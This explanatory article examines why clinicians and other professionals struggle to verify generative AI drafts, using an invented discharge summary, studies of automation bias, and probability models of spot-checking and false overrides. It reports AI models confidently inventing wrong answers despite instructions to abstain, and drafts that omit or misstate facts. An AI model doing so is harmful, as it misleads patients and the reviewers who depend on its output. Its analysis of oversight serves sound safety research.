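# Human checking of generative AI outputs in high-stakes work: why it is unreliable and what has been proposed

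## What it means to check the work of a generative system

Generative AI produces open-ended content such as text, code or images, whereas earlier systems mostly returned a score or a label. Doctors, lawyers, analysts and programmers use it to draft work they once wrote themselves. In high-stakes domains, where people can lose their lives, health, liberty or large sums of money if an error goes uncaught, the usual safeguard is human review, in which a responsible professional checks the draft before it takes effect. Review is one part of human oversight, the wider arrangement by which people monitor, correct, override or stop a system. Verifying a draft means establishing that it is correct and complete, using evidence other than how convincing it looks, so reading it and finding nothing odd is not enough. How well the safeguard works depends on whether professionals can verify drafts, including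 drafts better than their own.

### Forty statements and a signature

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman goes home after nine days in hospital with pneumonia. Her family doctor will need a discharge summary, which sets out her diagnoses, treatment, medicines and follow-up plan. A generative system drafts one from her record in seconds. Two of the draft's 40 statements are false. One gives the wrong day for a chest X-ray, which will harm nobody. The other lists a blood thinner among the medicines to continue, although the ward team stopped it on day six after a bleed. Both are hallucinations in the usual sense of generated content that is false or unsupported but reads as fact. The hospital doctor who must sign the summary has a few minutes to check it and does not know whether any of the statements are false.

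Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, studied 292 discharges from a single week at a Dutch academic hospital. For each stay, clinicians rated the doctor's own summary and a draft by the model GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. The drafts scored about the same as the doctors' summaries for correctness and lower for completeness. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 85.3%. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so the scores date quickly, but clinicians must still review and edit every draft in the tool's routine use.

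Errors can also be hard to see. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) includes an AI-written account of one man's hospital stay, split into 30 statements. The paper's checking software found support in his record for 27, no support for 2, and no mention of the remaining one. The account said that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, they had done so for procedures. Because he had both septic shock and a breathing tube, a reader who had not met him would have no reason to question the sentence.

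### How a page of prose differs from a score

Suppose the hospital also used a classifier that estimates each patient's chance of readmission, and it returned 31% for this woman. The doctor could not verify that number either, but would not need to. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a study of policing, explains that the builders of such a tool settle what a right answer is when they define the task, and can then count how often the tool gets it wrong. The person who receives the score considers circumstances the tool had no information about and decides what to do, without being asked to redo the calculation.

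Prose allows no such division of labour. The discharge summary makes 40 claims, some more important than others, so a figure such as "95% correct" doesn't show whether the errors concern dates or drugs. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu note in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 review of about 50 papers for Microsoft, that most research on how people use AI advice assumes that someone knows the right answer and that an output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Often neither assumption holds for generated text. Relins and Birks point out that such text can mislead even without a false sentence, through what it emphasises or omits.

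The false sentence about the blood thinner also reads as smoothly as the 38 true ones. Passi and colleagues report that users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, particularly when proper evaluation takes effort. The quality of the reasoning in a colleague's report is at least some guide to the quality of its conclusion, but Relins and Birks argue that a model's polished prose is not.

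There is also no single correct summary to compare the draft with. Two good doctors would write different ones, and they may not agree on what counts as an error. Chung and colleagues had three clinicians judge each of 13,290 statements against the patient's notes. On short single-claim statements from AI-written summaries, the clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time. Where at least one of them had marked a statement as unsupported, agreement fell to 34%. Selecting only those statements necessarily lowers the figure, but it still gives little reason to assume that everyone who checks a statement will recognize an error in it.

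### Four things a checker may have to establish

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, an essay by a physician (Ashoo, 2026), divides the checking of a medical answer into three steps, each much harder than the last. The reviewer first checks whether the sources exist and contain the information claimed. For the discharge summary, this means finding the entry in the record behind each statement. Ashoo rightly calls this step straightforward, but it is slow. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours on their judgements, or nearly two and a half minutes on each. At that pace, checking 40 statements would take more than an hour and a half. The woman's own doctor would be faster than someone new to the case, but hardly fast enough to finish in a few minutes.

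An output can draw on a real source and still misrepresent it. In the breathing tube example, the record contained both the tube and the shock, and the only error was the claim that one was the reason for the other. With research literature, the equivalent errors are overstating a finding or applying a trial to patients it excluded. To catch these errors, the reviewer has to understand the source as well as find it.

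The checker also has to judge whether the conclusion follows for this case. Suppose the draft recommends a routine blood test in six weeks. Every cited fact might be accurate, and six weeks might still be far too long for a woman who has just bled. Ashoo says of this step, "who has the time", and stresses that a recommendation can be wrong even when each citation is legitimate and each sentence defensible.

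A checker also has to establish that nothing important is missing, which Ashoo's list does not cover. If a nurse recorded a reaction to penicillin and the draft leaves it out, the doctor could verify all 40 statements in the draft without discovering the omission. Finding it requires going through the record and asking what the draft should include. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) gives a missing allergy as a typical fault of a fluent summary, and audits of related tools suggest that such faults are common. *One note in three* (2026) collects several audits of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from a conversation between doctor and patient. In one audit, covering five products and 14 simulated consultations, omissions made up 76% of all errors. In another, which used ChatGPT-4 on transcripts, they made up 86%. These percentages are shares of the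 errors that auditors found, so they don't show how many notes had errors, but they do suggest that a reviewer who checks only the sentences on the page would miss most of the errors.

If a checker asks the system to justify its answer instead of checking the answer directly, the justification is also generated text. Ashoo warns against treating it as a record of how the system reached its answer, as do Relins and Birks.

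### The central argument

The worry about human review comes down to three steps.

1. A generative system helps most where it exceeds what the responsible person can do in the time available.
2. In those places the person is least able to check what it produces.
3. A rule that a person must check the output therefore gives less protection than it appears to.

The discharge summary shows how the first two steps connect. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026) observes that no single clinician has seen everything that happened to the patient, because a team treated her. The evidence is spread across admission notes, ward rounds, operation notes and test results, and about 80% of a typical electronic record is free text. The system is useful because it can get through this material in seconds, while the doctor doesn't have the hours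 needed to read it. But to check the draft fully, the doctor would have to read it all anyway.

Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in an analysis, a reviewer must either already know the correct analysis or work it out. In the first case the reviewer did not need the system, and in the second the reviewer has done the job the system was supposed to take over. They conclude that it is incoherent to promise both full labour savings and meaningful human judgement over the same work.

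That is too strong as a general claim, because checking can take far less work than doing. Passi and colleagues borrow the example of a maze. If an AI's answer is only that a path exists from entrance to exit, the user has to solve the maze to be sure, but if the AI also draws the path, the user can simply trace it. For mathematics, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, describe proof assistants such as Lean, programs that mechanically check a formally written proof, so that no one has to rely on the model's claim that it is correct.

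So the second step depends on the task. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes tasks that have what it calls bounded checks from tasks that don't. It concedes that overseeing AI takes less effort than doing the work when such a check exists, but claims that the most useful applications, such as ill-structured modelling and unfamiliar problems, have none. A discharge summary needs both kinds of checking. The doctor can compare the blood thinner in the summary with the drug chart in a minute, provided someone thinks to look, but no quick lookup will settle whether something important is missing.

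The third step is a claim about degree. People who make this argument can accept that a doctor who remembers the bleed will strike out the blood thinner at once. They deny that a signature is good evidence that someone has verified the 40 statements above it. How often reviewers catch errors in practice has to be measured and cannot be settled by the argument alone.

### The same problem in the control room

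*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this difficulty in chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Companies installed automatic control because it did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to monitor whether it was working properly. Bainbridge saw two obstacles. The operator has to know what correct behaviour would look like, which takes special training or displays. And when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can at best judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should determine whether its decisions are accepted, and Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task".

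People are also bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Requiring operators to keep a written log did not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The skills needed to step in also decay without use. Bainbridge feared that the plants of the day were relying on operators who had learned by controlling the process manually, and that later operators would never get that experience.

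Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments up to that point in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that both experts and beginners relied too much on automation. Practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented biased decisions.

The half-hour limit on attention is weak evidence about document review, because a doctor checking a draft is not watching a dial for hours. The text stays still, and the doctor can stop and open the record at any point. The irony about monitoring a superior performer still applies, and generated prose makes it worse in one respect. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a false sentence in fluent text does not stand out.

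### Bias, reliance, trust and the gap

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, uses the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Someone who acts on a wrong recommendation makes a commission error, and someone who overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm makes an omission error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment from 2017, measured both in people prescribing with computerised alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. The doctor who signs without noticing that the penicillin reaction is unmentioned makes an omission error. The missing reaction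 itself is an omission, which here means something that belongs in the output but is not there.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Passi and colleagues call accepting wrong outputs overreliance and ignoring correct ones under-reliance. Researchers can measure overreliance through the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. Under-reliance does visible damage when it leads to a false override, in which the reviewer changes a correct output into a wrong one. A rival definition judges the policy rather than the outcome of a single case. Under that definition, a person who is right 60% of the time and defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time relies on it appropriately, even when the system is wrong. This is a sensible way to choose tools, but it does not help a doctor find a particular error, such as one involving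 a blood thinner. The case-by-case definition is therefore the relevant one for a document that someone must sign.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They defined trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. A person can rely on a system without trusting it, as when a hurried doctor distrusts a draft but signs it anyway. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See gave the idea of calibrated trust its standard form, but credited calibration to Muir (1987) and to Lee and Moray (1994).

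They added two measures that matter for generated text. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability, and specificity is whether that trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A doctor who expects 95% of the statements in these drafts to be true has perfectly calibrated trust in the invented summary but doesn't know which two statements are false. Trust in the system as a whole is an especially poor guide when ability varies from task to task. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the performance of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that the systems may excel at difficult tasks but fail at some that look simpler.

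The last term, "verification gap", has several meanings. Ding and colleagues use it for a shortage of published evidence. Of 24 automated research systems they examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. *IACDM* (2026), a proposal for organising AI-assisted programming, uses the term for the difference between what a model generates and what the same model can verify. Machine-learning researchers also write about a "generation-verification gap", which *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces through their work. They usually assume that models are better at checking answers than at producing them, which is nearly the reverse of the worry about human review.

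From here on, the verification gap is the difference between what a system can produce and what the people responsible for it can check with the time and knowledge they have. This is closest to what Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the "measurability gap", the difference between what AI agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify. In their economic model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because verification depends on human time and experience.

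## Arguments for expecting human review to fail

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, say this advice rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can look after patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors at the same time. In a JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued that people are prone to err, that their vigilance is unreliable, and that medicine relies on it too heavily to keep AI safe. They also suggested ways to design work so that vigilance is more effective. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, reports the legal scholar Price's view that rushed care leaves little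 room for careful oversight, and that regulators should eventually evaluate medical AI as a tool that works without constant clinician supervision.

Each of these arguments depends on a mechanism, and each mechanism requires conditions that only some kinds of review meet.

### Smooth prose and rare mistakes

People judge whether a statement is true partly by how easily they take it in, which psychologists call processing fluency. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) explains that this habit used to serve readers reasonably well because polished writing took education and editing, so polish was some evidence that a knowledgeable person had worked on the text. A language model produces the same polish with almost no effort, and *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* notes that its output is fluent "whether or not it is correct". Readers who still treat polish as evidence fall into what the first paper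 calls the "Fluency Trap". In that paper's experiment, readers without other signals did not rate fluent false text lower than true text. The average ratings were 6.28 for false text and 5.78 for true text, a difference well within chance. This is only weak evidence that readers can never tell the two apart.

Confident wording also makes human review less reliable. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes how doctors normally handle doubt. When something feels wrong, they "perk up" and watch more closely, then step back to think or ask someone. A confidently phrased answer can remove the feeling of doubt while leaving the medical question open, so the doctor never checks the answer. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) adds that people who are short of time judge an answer by whether it sounds right.

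All this applies only when the reader has little besides the prose to go on. A doctor who remembers that the woman in the invented case bled on day six will compare "continue the blood thinner" with that memory, however well the sentence reads. Hunton and colleagues point out that a conflict with what clinicians already know can prompt them to check again in this way.

One argument is that reviewers will miss errors because errors are rare. If one summary in 50 contains a serious error and a doctor signs ten a week, she will meet a serious error about once every five weeks, without knowing when, and do dozens of checks in between that find nothing. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when models rarely err, and so miss the few errors that occur. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported on an experiment in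 which 20 doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, and 90% of them said they trusted the AI's performance. The researchers suggested that the doctors may have missed errors because they became less vigilant when most drafts had nothing wrong with them.

The argument shows that review contributes less as systems improve, but not that better systems are more dangerous. Suppose a system improves from ten serious errors per 100 drafts to one, and the reviewers grow so complacent that their detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. Uncaught errors still drop, from 2 per 100 drafts to 0.6, but a hospital that counts on the 80% rate will overestimate its protection. The argument is weaker for checks that a reviewer carries out on every draft regardless of suspicion, such as comparing the medicines with the drug chart. Even these need some attention, as Bainbridge's point about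 written logs suggests.

### Working from someone else's draft

When AI drafts a summary, the doctor no longer has to decide what belongs in it, only whether to change it. Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, describe this as a shift from active formulation to passive verification. Anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgements towards it, becomes a risk because the draft supplies a first answer to every question at once. AHRQ names the related habits of functional fixedness, in which a plausible suggested diagnosis makes clinicians less likely to consider rarer ones, and confirmation bias, in which they scrutinise an output less when it agrees with what they already suspected.

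People who check a chatbot's answer may be anchored to a view that they put into the question themselves. Hunton and colleagues note that a clinician's framing of the question shapes the answer, and that the model rarely challenges the clinician's reasoning. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and asks about pneumonia may get back a well-organised version of the same suspicion and count it as a second opinion.

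Disagreeing with an AI tool can also take more work and carry more risk than agreeing with it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues imagine a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. To override the tool, the specialist must document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and becomes liable if the tool is right. Their example is an image-reading tool, but someone editing AI-generated text faces a milder version of the same imbalance, because they need a reason to delete a sentence but can leave it alone without effort.

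Anchoring requires the reviewer to see the draft before forming a judgment. If the doctor has already decided which medicines the woman should go home with, the doctor reads the draft by comparing it with that list. Deciding first takes up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

Omissions are harder to catch, because the reviewer has no sentence to question when the penicillin reaction is missing. The main objection to clinician review in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI scribes, is that clinicians may have to answer for text they did not fully write, even though the text gives little sign of what is missing or how the emphasis has shifted.

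Some omissions are failures to connect a recommendation with a relevant fact about the patient. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study in ophthalmology, gives the example of a draft that recommends a six-month review for a glaucoma patient who should return in three months because they do not follow treatment reliably. Six months looks reasonable unless the reader considers that fact. The study's data mostly captured obvious discrepancies, so it raises these subtler errors as a concern but does not show how common they are.

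Newer models can leave out more than older ones. A November 2026 report by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on a question-answering test for coding agents because it was more likely to omit key facts.

Reviewers can catch omissions if they were present for the events. A doctor who spoke to a patient an hour ago may well notice that the scribe's note omits the patient's chest pain. A fixed form also helps, because a missing allergy leaves a required field visibly blank. But it only helps with items its designer thought to include, and it would not have exposed the glaucoma error.

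### Asking the system for its reasons

Suppose the doctor asks the system why the blood thinner is on the list. The system answers that the woman has an irregular heartbeat and a raised risk of stroke. Both statements may be true, but neither has anything to do with the bleed. The system may have copied the drug into the draft from an old admission list, but its explanation is also generated text and may not mention this. The doctor now has two texts from one source and can easily mistake them for two independent pieces of evidence. *Ascertaining Learning* makes a similar point about mathematics students, who learn from step-by-step explanations when these are correct but find errors persuasive when the explanations are wrong.

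Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) write in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that readers can retrieve and challenge the sources of a historian or journalist, whereas generative systems keep no links to their sources. That is out of date for many clinical tools, which now supply references. Hunton and colleagues say these references make it easier to double-check an answer. But an answer can cite the right sources without indicating the model's confidence or which alternatives it considered.

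A reason given by an AI system is useful to the extent that the reader can check it without the system. If the reason is "Stopped on day six, see the ward note", a doctor can check the note, whether or not the system used it. An appeal to the patient's overall risk doesn't give the doctor anything specific to check.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

According to the argument from competence, checking hard work takes roughly the skill needed to do it. *Ascertaining Learning* gives the most careful version, because it begins with cases where this is false. One such case is finding an eigenvector of a matrix *A*, which is a non-zero vector *v* such that *Av* = λ*v* for some number λ. Finding one requires a method, but a student who has never learned the method can still check a proposed answer. If a system proposes *v* = (1, 1) for the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the student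 can multiply, get (3, 3), and confirm that the answer is right with λ = 3. The paper calls this a bounded check, because it confirms the result without reconstructing the work.

The paper's list of bounded checks includes two kinds that a reviewer should distinguish. Multiplying the matrix by the proposed eigenvector shows whether the answer is correct. Other checks, such as confirming that a probability lies between 0 and 1 or that a result has a sensible order of magnitude, catch only some wrong answers. If the true probability is 0.2, an answer of 0.7 still passes. Many quick checks in professional work are of this weaker kind, such as checking that a dose is within the normal range, when it may still be wrong for the patient.

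For other questions, no such test exists. Suppose a system models a growing population with an exponential curve, which rises ever faster, when it should have used a logistic curve, which levels off as the population approaches a limit. Early on, the two curves look almost the same. Substituting numbers into the exponential equation won't reveal the mistake, because the mistake was choosing that equation. To see it, the student has to know something about populations and their limits. According to *Ascertaining Learning*, such judgements require roughly the same skill as the work itself. It adds that checking often requires even more skill, because a plausible mistake is easier to avoid than to spot. That addition is speculative, but the basic claim fits the discharge summary, since judging whether six weeks is too long to wait for a blood test takes the same medical knowledge as choosing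 the interval.

People are also likely to lack the competence to check AI outputs where they most want help. Hunton and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians are generally accurate at recognising problems at or beyond the limits of their expertise. The article warns of "the blind leading the blind", since clinicians may well turn to AI at the right moments but be least able to supervise it then.

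People may also fail to notice that they don't understand what they are checking. *Ascertaining Learning* cites findings that people's confidence in having understood technical material correlates only weakly with their measured understanding, and that undergraduates judging whether a proof is valid may rely on its format, symbols or apparent authority. Specialists in a familiar field are better equipped than undergraduates to judge such material, so these findings apply mostly to people working outside their expertise.

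The argument fails where someone can build a decisive test, such as a formal proof checker for mathematics. It also fails where the reviewer knows more than the system about the point being checked, which is common for facts about a particular patient and less common for general medical knowledge.

### The verification tax

Miura and colleagues use the term "verification tax" for the time and attention that clinicians spend finding out whether a draft is right, including the search for omissions and for advice that doesn't suit the patient. A draft that looks finished encourages clinicians to trust it early, so finding what is wrong with it takes deliberate effort. If nobody assigns this work, it falls to the doctor by default, and a tool that a hospital bought to reduce the doctor's workload only changes what that work consists of.

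Suppose a doctor needs 20 minutes to write a summary and 15 to check an AI-generated one thoroughly, so the tool saves five minutes. If the hospital has counted on saving 20 and filled the time with other patients, the doctor must either run late or check less. Checking less is easier, and nobody will notice that day. The time needed for checking therefore matters for safety as well as efficiency, because the people who check least save the most time. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* accordingly argues that evaluations of scribes should count the effort of reviewing and editing, and should also cover the other staff who use the record.

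Miura and colleagues propose that nurses with advanced training do a first review in protected time, but they admit that without the protected time this may only move the work of checking from doctors to nurses. Their opinion article does not measure how much work checking takes. It must take far less when each statement links to the entry that supports it than when the reviewer has to search a nine-day record for something that may not be there.

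### How often current models guess

These arguments would matter less if models had learned to say when they don't know something. Some have made far more progress on this than others. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test by Artificial Analysis that measures it. The questions have short, exact answers that only an expert would know, in fields that include health and law. The model gets no documents or search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

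incorrect ÷ (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it does not know, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

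A hallucination rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. The firm also publishes an index, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Opus 5.5's index score of 48 and its hallucination rate together imply that it got about 65 questions in 100 right and 17 wrong. Similar arithmetic gives the following approximate figures for the two Gemini models.

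| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Excluding partly correct answers, about one in five of Opus 5.5's answers was wrong, compared with about one in 24 of Argon's. But Opus 5.5 also answered more questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest rate of the four, had the second-highest share of correct answers among all the models tested. So a high share of correct answers is a poor guide to whether a model will decline to answer when it can't answer correctly.

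The test shows that leading models still invent answers after an explicit instruction not to, but these figures are not error rates for clinical drafts. The questions are deliberately hard, and for the current version Artificial Analysis (2026) removed those that had become too easy for models. A system that drafts a summary also has the patient's record to work from. Progress has also been uneven. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50%, but the figure rose to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

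One of the test's questions asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, and Jackson and colleagues give 28.0 as an example of a wrong one. Without a reference table, a reviewer would have no more reason to doubt 28.0 than 24.8. If the model said it was not certain instead of guessing, the reviewer would know to look up this value. Models that abstain more therefore weaken the argument from fluency, but they also strengthen the argument from rarity, since fewer wrong answers remain.

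### The comparison with junior colleagues

Much of this is not new. Consultants have always signed notes that trainees wrote, and law partners have signed their associates' briefs. Checking is often easier than producing, and a partner can, for example, look up a cited case in a minute without being able to write the brief. Trainees also write smoothly, leave things out and anchor whoever reads their drafts, so those mechanisms give no special reason to distrust AI. If they do weaken review, then checking juniors' work was probably always a weaker safeguard than the signature implied.

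The comparison fails because a trainee's work has safeguards that an AI draft lacks. A trainee who drafts a discharge summary has usually met the patient and has reason to check the draft before handing it over, so the consultant's review is a second check. With an AI draft, that review may be the first check by anyone who has met the patient. A trainee who signs off a drug that the team had stopped will also have to explain the mistake. Carson and colleagues add that trust in human experts often rests on professional accountability and ethical obligations, which a model does not have.

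Some checking also happens in conversation. Hunton and colleagues mention a colleague's raised eyebrow, follow-up question or dissent. Any of these can make a clinician think again, and a private exchange with a chatbot lacks them. Over months, a consultant also learns which trainee is careless about doses and checks that trainee's doses more closely. Users can learn a model's weaknesses too, but Miura and colleagues warn that its behaviour can change when the vendor updates it, which makes part of that knowledge out of date.

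Most importantly, the senior person usually knows more than the junior. That is much less certain when a clinician checks AI output, since Hunton and colleagues report that recent systems have in many cases outscored expert clinicians on standard tests of clinical reasoning. The analogy therefore works best when a specialist reads a draft note of a consultation she has just held, and worst when a generalist asks about a disease she has never treated, because the generalist is then closer to the trainee than to the consultant.

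## Models of how much a check is worth

At the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study, a doctor with 12 minutes can check about five of the discharge summary's 40 statements against the record. Suppose she picks five at random, finds them all true and signs the summary. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much she has learned about the whole document.

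### Five statements out of forty

Let *n* be the number of statements in a draft, *k* the number of false ones and *b* the number the doctor checks. A flawed draft passes only if all *b* statements happen to come from the *n* − *k* true ones. There are C(*n*, *b*) ways to choose *b* statements from *n*, and C(*n* − *k*, *b*) of them contain no false statement. The chance *q* that a flawed draft passes is therefore

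*q* = C(*n* − *k*, *b*) ÷ C(*n*, *b*).

For the invented summary, *n* = 40, *k* = 2 and *b* = 5, which gives 501,942 ÷ 658,008. The flawed summary passes about 76% of the time.

The doctor doesn't know whether this draft is flawed, so she also needs *p*, the probability before any check that a draft contains no false statement. A sound draft always passes. A pass therefore comes from a sound draft with probability *p* and from a flawed one with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, and the chance that a draft which passed is sound is

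*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Bańka and Chudziak call this the Predictive Value of Pass. If half of all drafts are sound, it is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.763), or about 57%. Twelve minutes of checking have therefore raised the doctor's confidence that the draft is sound from 50% to 57%. If 90% of drafts are sound, a pass raises it from 90% to 92%. She can then feel fairly safe, but nearly all of her confidence comes from the tool's record.

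The value of a pass falls as documents get longer. In the table, every flawed draft has two false statements, and half of all drafts are sound. The last two columns show how many statements the doctor must check for a pass to be worth 0.8 or 0.9.

| Statements in the draft | Flawed draft passes five checks | Value of a pass | Checks needed for 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
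| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

For the 40-statement summary, 20 checks would take nearly 50 minutes. The number of checks needed depends on the stakes. If accepting a sound draft brings a benefit *V* and accepting a flawed one brings a loss *L*, accepting makes sense only when the value of a pass is at least *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the benefit, this minimum is 0.9, and the doctor has to check 27 statements.

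Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations on documents they assembled from claims already labeled as supported or unsupported. The value of a pass fell from 0.820 at 10 claims to 0.532 at 80, as the formula predicts. A computer drew the samples and checked them against the labels, so the match confirms the algebra but is not evidence of how people review.

Real reviewers differ from the model in several ways. First, they don't choose statements at random. Five random checks would include the false statement about the blood thinner only one time in eight. A doctor who compares every medicine with the drug chart will find it, so a directed check can be worth far more than the formula implies. But checking only what looks odd may do worse than checking at random, because the false statement doesn't look odd.

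The model also assumes that a reviewer recognises every false statement she checks. Suppose a doctor reads all 40 statements but recognises each of the two false ones only half the time. If the misses are independent, she misses both 25% of the time and a pass is worth 0.80, about the same as when a perfect checker reads only 20 statements. If she relies on memory instead of opening the record, she may miss both for the same reason. She would then miss both half the time, and a pass would be worth only 0.67.

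The steep fall with length also depends on keeping the number of errors fixed. When Bańka and Chudziak made a fifth of the claims false at every length, the value of a pass fell only from 0.819 to 0.761. A tool that makes errors at a constant rate per statement would behave more like this. The fixed-number case fits the long drafts with very few errors that better tools produce. Checking a sample of the statements on the page cannot reveal the missing penicillin reaction in either case.

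### When review makes a draft worse

So far the reviewer has never changed a true statement into a false one. Allowing for that takes only plain arithmetic. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of its statements that are right. Let *d* be the share of wrong statements that the reviewer detects and corrects, and *f* the false override rate, the share of right statements that she changes into wrong ones. Then

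accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

The first term is the share of all statements that were right and that she left alone, and the second is the share that were wrong and that she corrected. Review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*, that is, if she corrects more wrong statements than she makes right ones wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) uses the same sum for language models that revise their own answers.

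The invented summary has 38 true statements out of 40, so *a* = 0.95. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such statements when the reviewer wrongly changes one true statement in 50 (*f* = 0.02), and then to statements from a more accurate system.

| AI accuracy (*a*) | Detection and correction (*d*) | Errors corrected | Right statements spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 25 | 19 | 0.956 |
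| 0.95 | 0.2 | 10 | 19 | 0.941 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 0.980 |

When the output is 95% accurate, the reviewer must correct more than 38% of the errors to improve it. At 99% accuracy, 1,000 statements contain only ten errors, and she makes about 20 correct statements wrong while looking for them, so the output gets worse even if she corrects all ten. If she corrected half the errors, she would improve the output only if she spoiled fewer than about one correct statement in 200.

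Overrides can do this much damage in practice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judging whether statements were lies were right 76% of the time, although the model advising them was right 90% of the time. They must therefore have overturned at least 15% of the model's correct judgements. This is an unfavourable case for human review, since people are known to be poor at spotting lies, and the model returned a label rather than a document.

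When *a* rises in the formula, *d* can change too. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied face recognition systems, which sometimes match photographs of two different people. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but reviewers caught a smaller share of those that remained. Even so, review by untrained people significantly reduced false matches under a range of settings.

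The false override rate also varies. A doctor who changes a medicine only after finding the entry on the drug chart will rarely replace a correct one, and will do so less often than a doctor who rewrites a recommendation because it feels wrong. The result that nobody can improve on 99% accuracy therefore applies to reviewers who wrongly change one correct statement in 50, and many checks against a record should have a lower error rate than that.

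The sum also weights all errors equally. With *a* = 0.99, *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.02, the reviewer corrects five errors per 1,000 statements and introduces about 20. If the five include errors about blood thinners and the 20 are wrong dates, the review leaves patients better off. With these values, review does more good than harm if the average error it removes is at least four times as harmful as the average error it adds.

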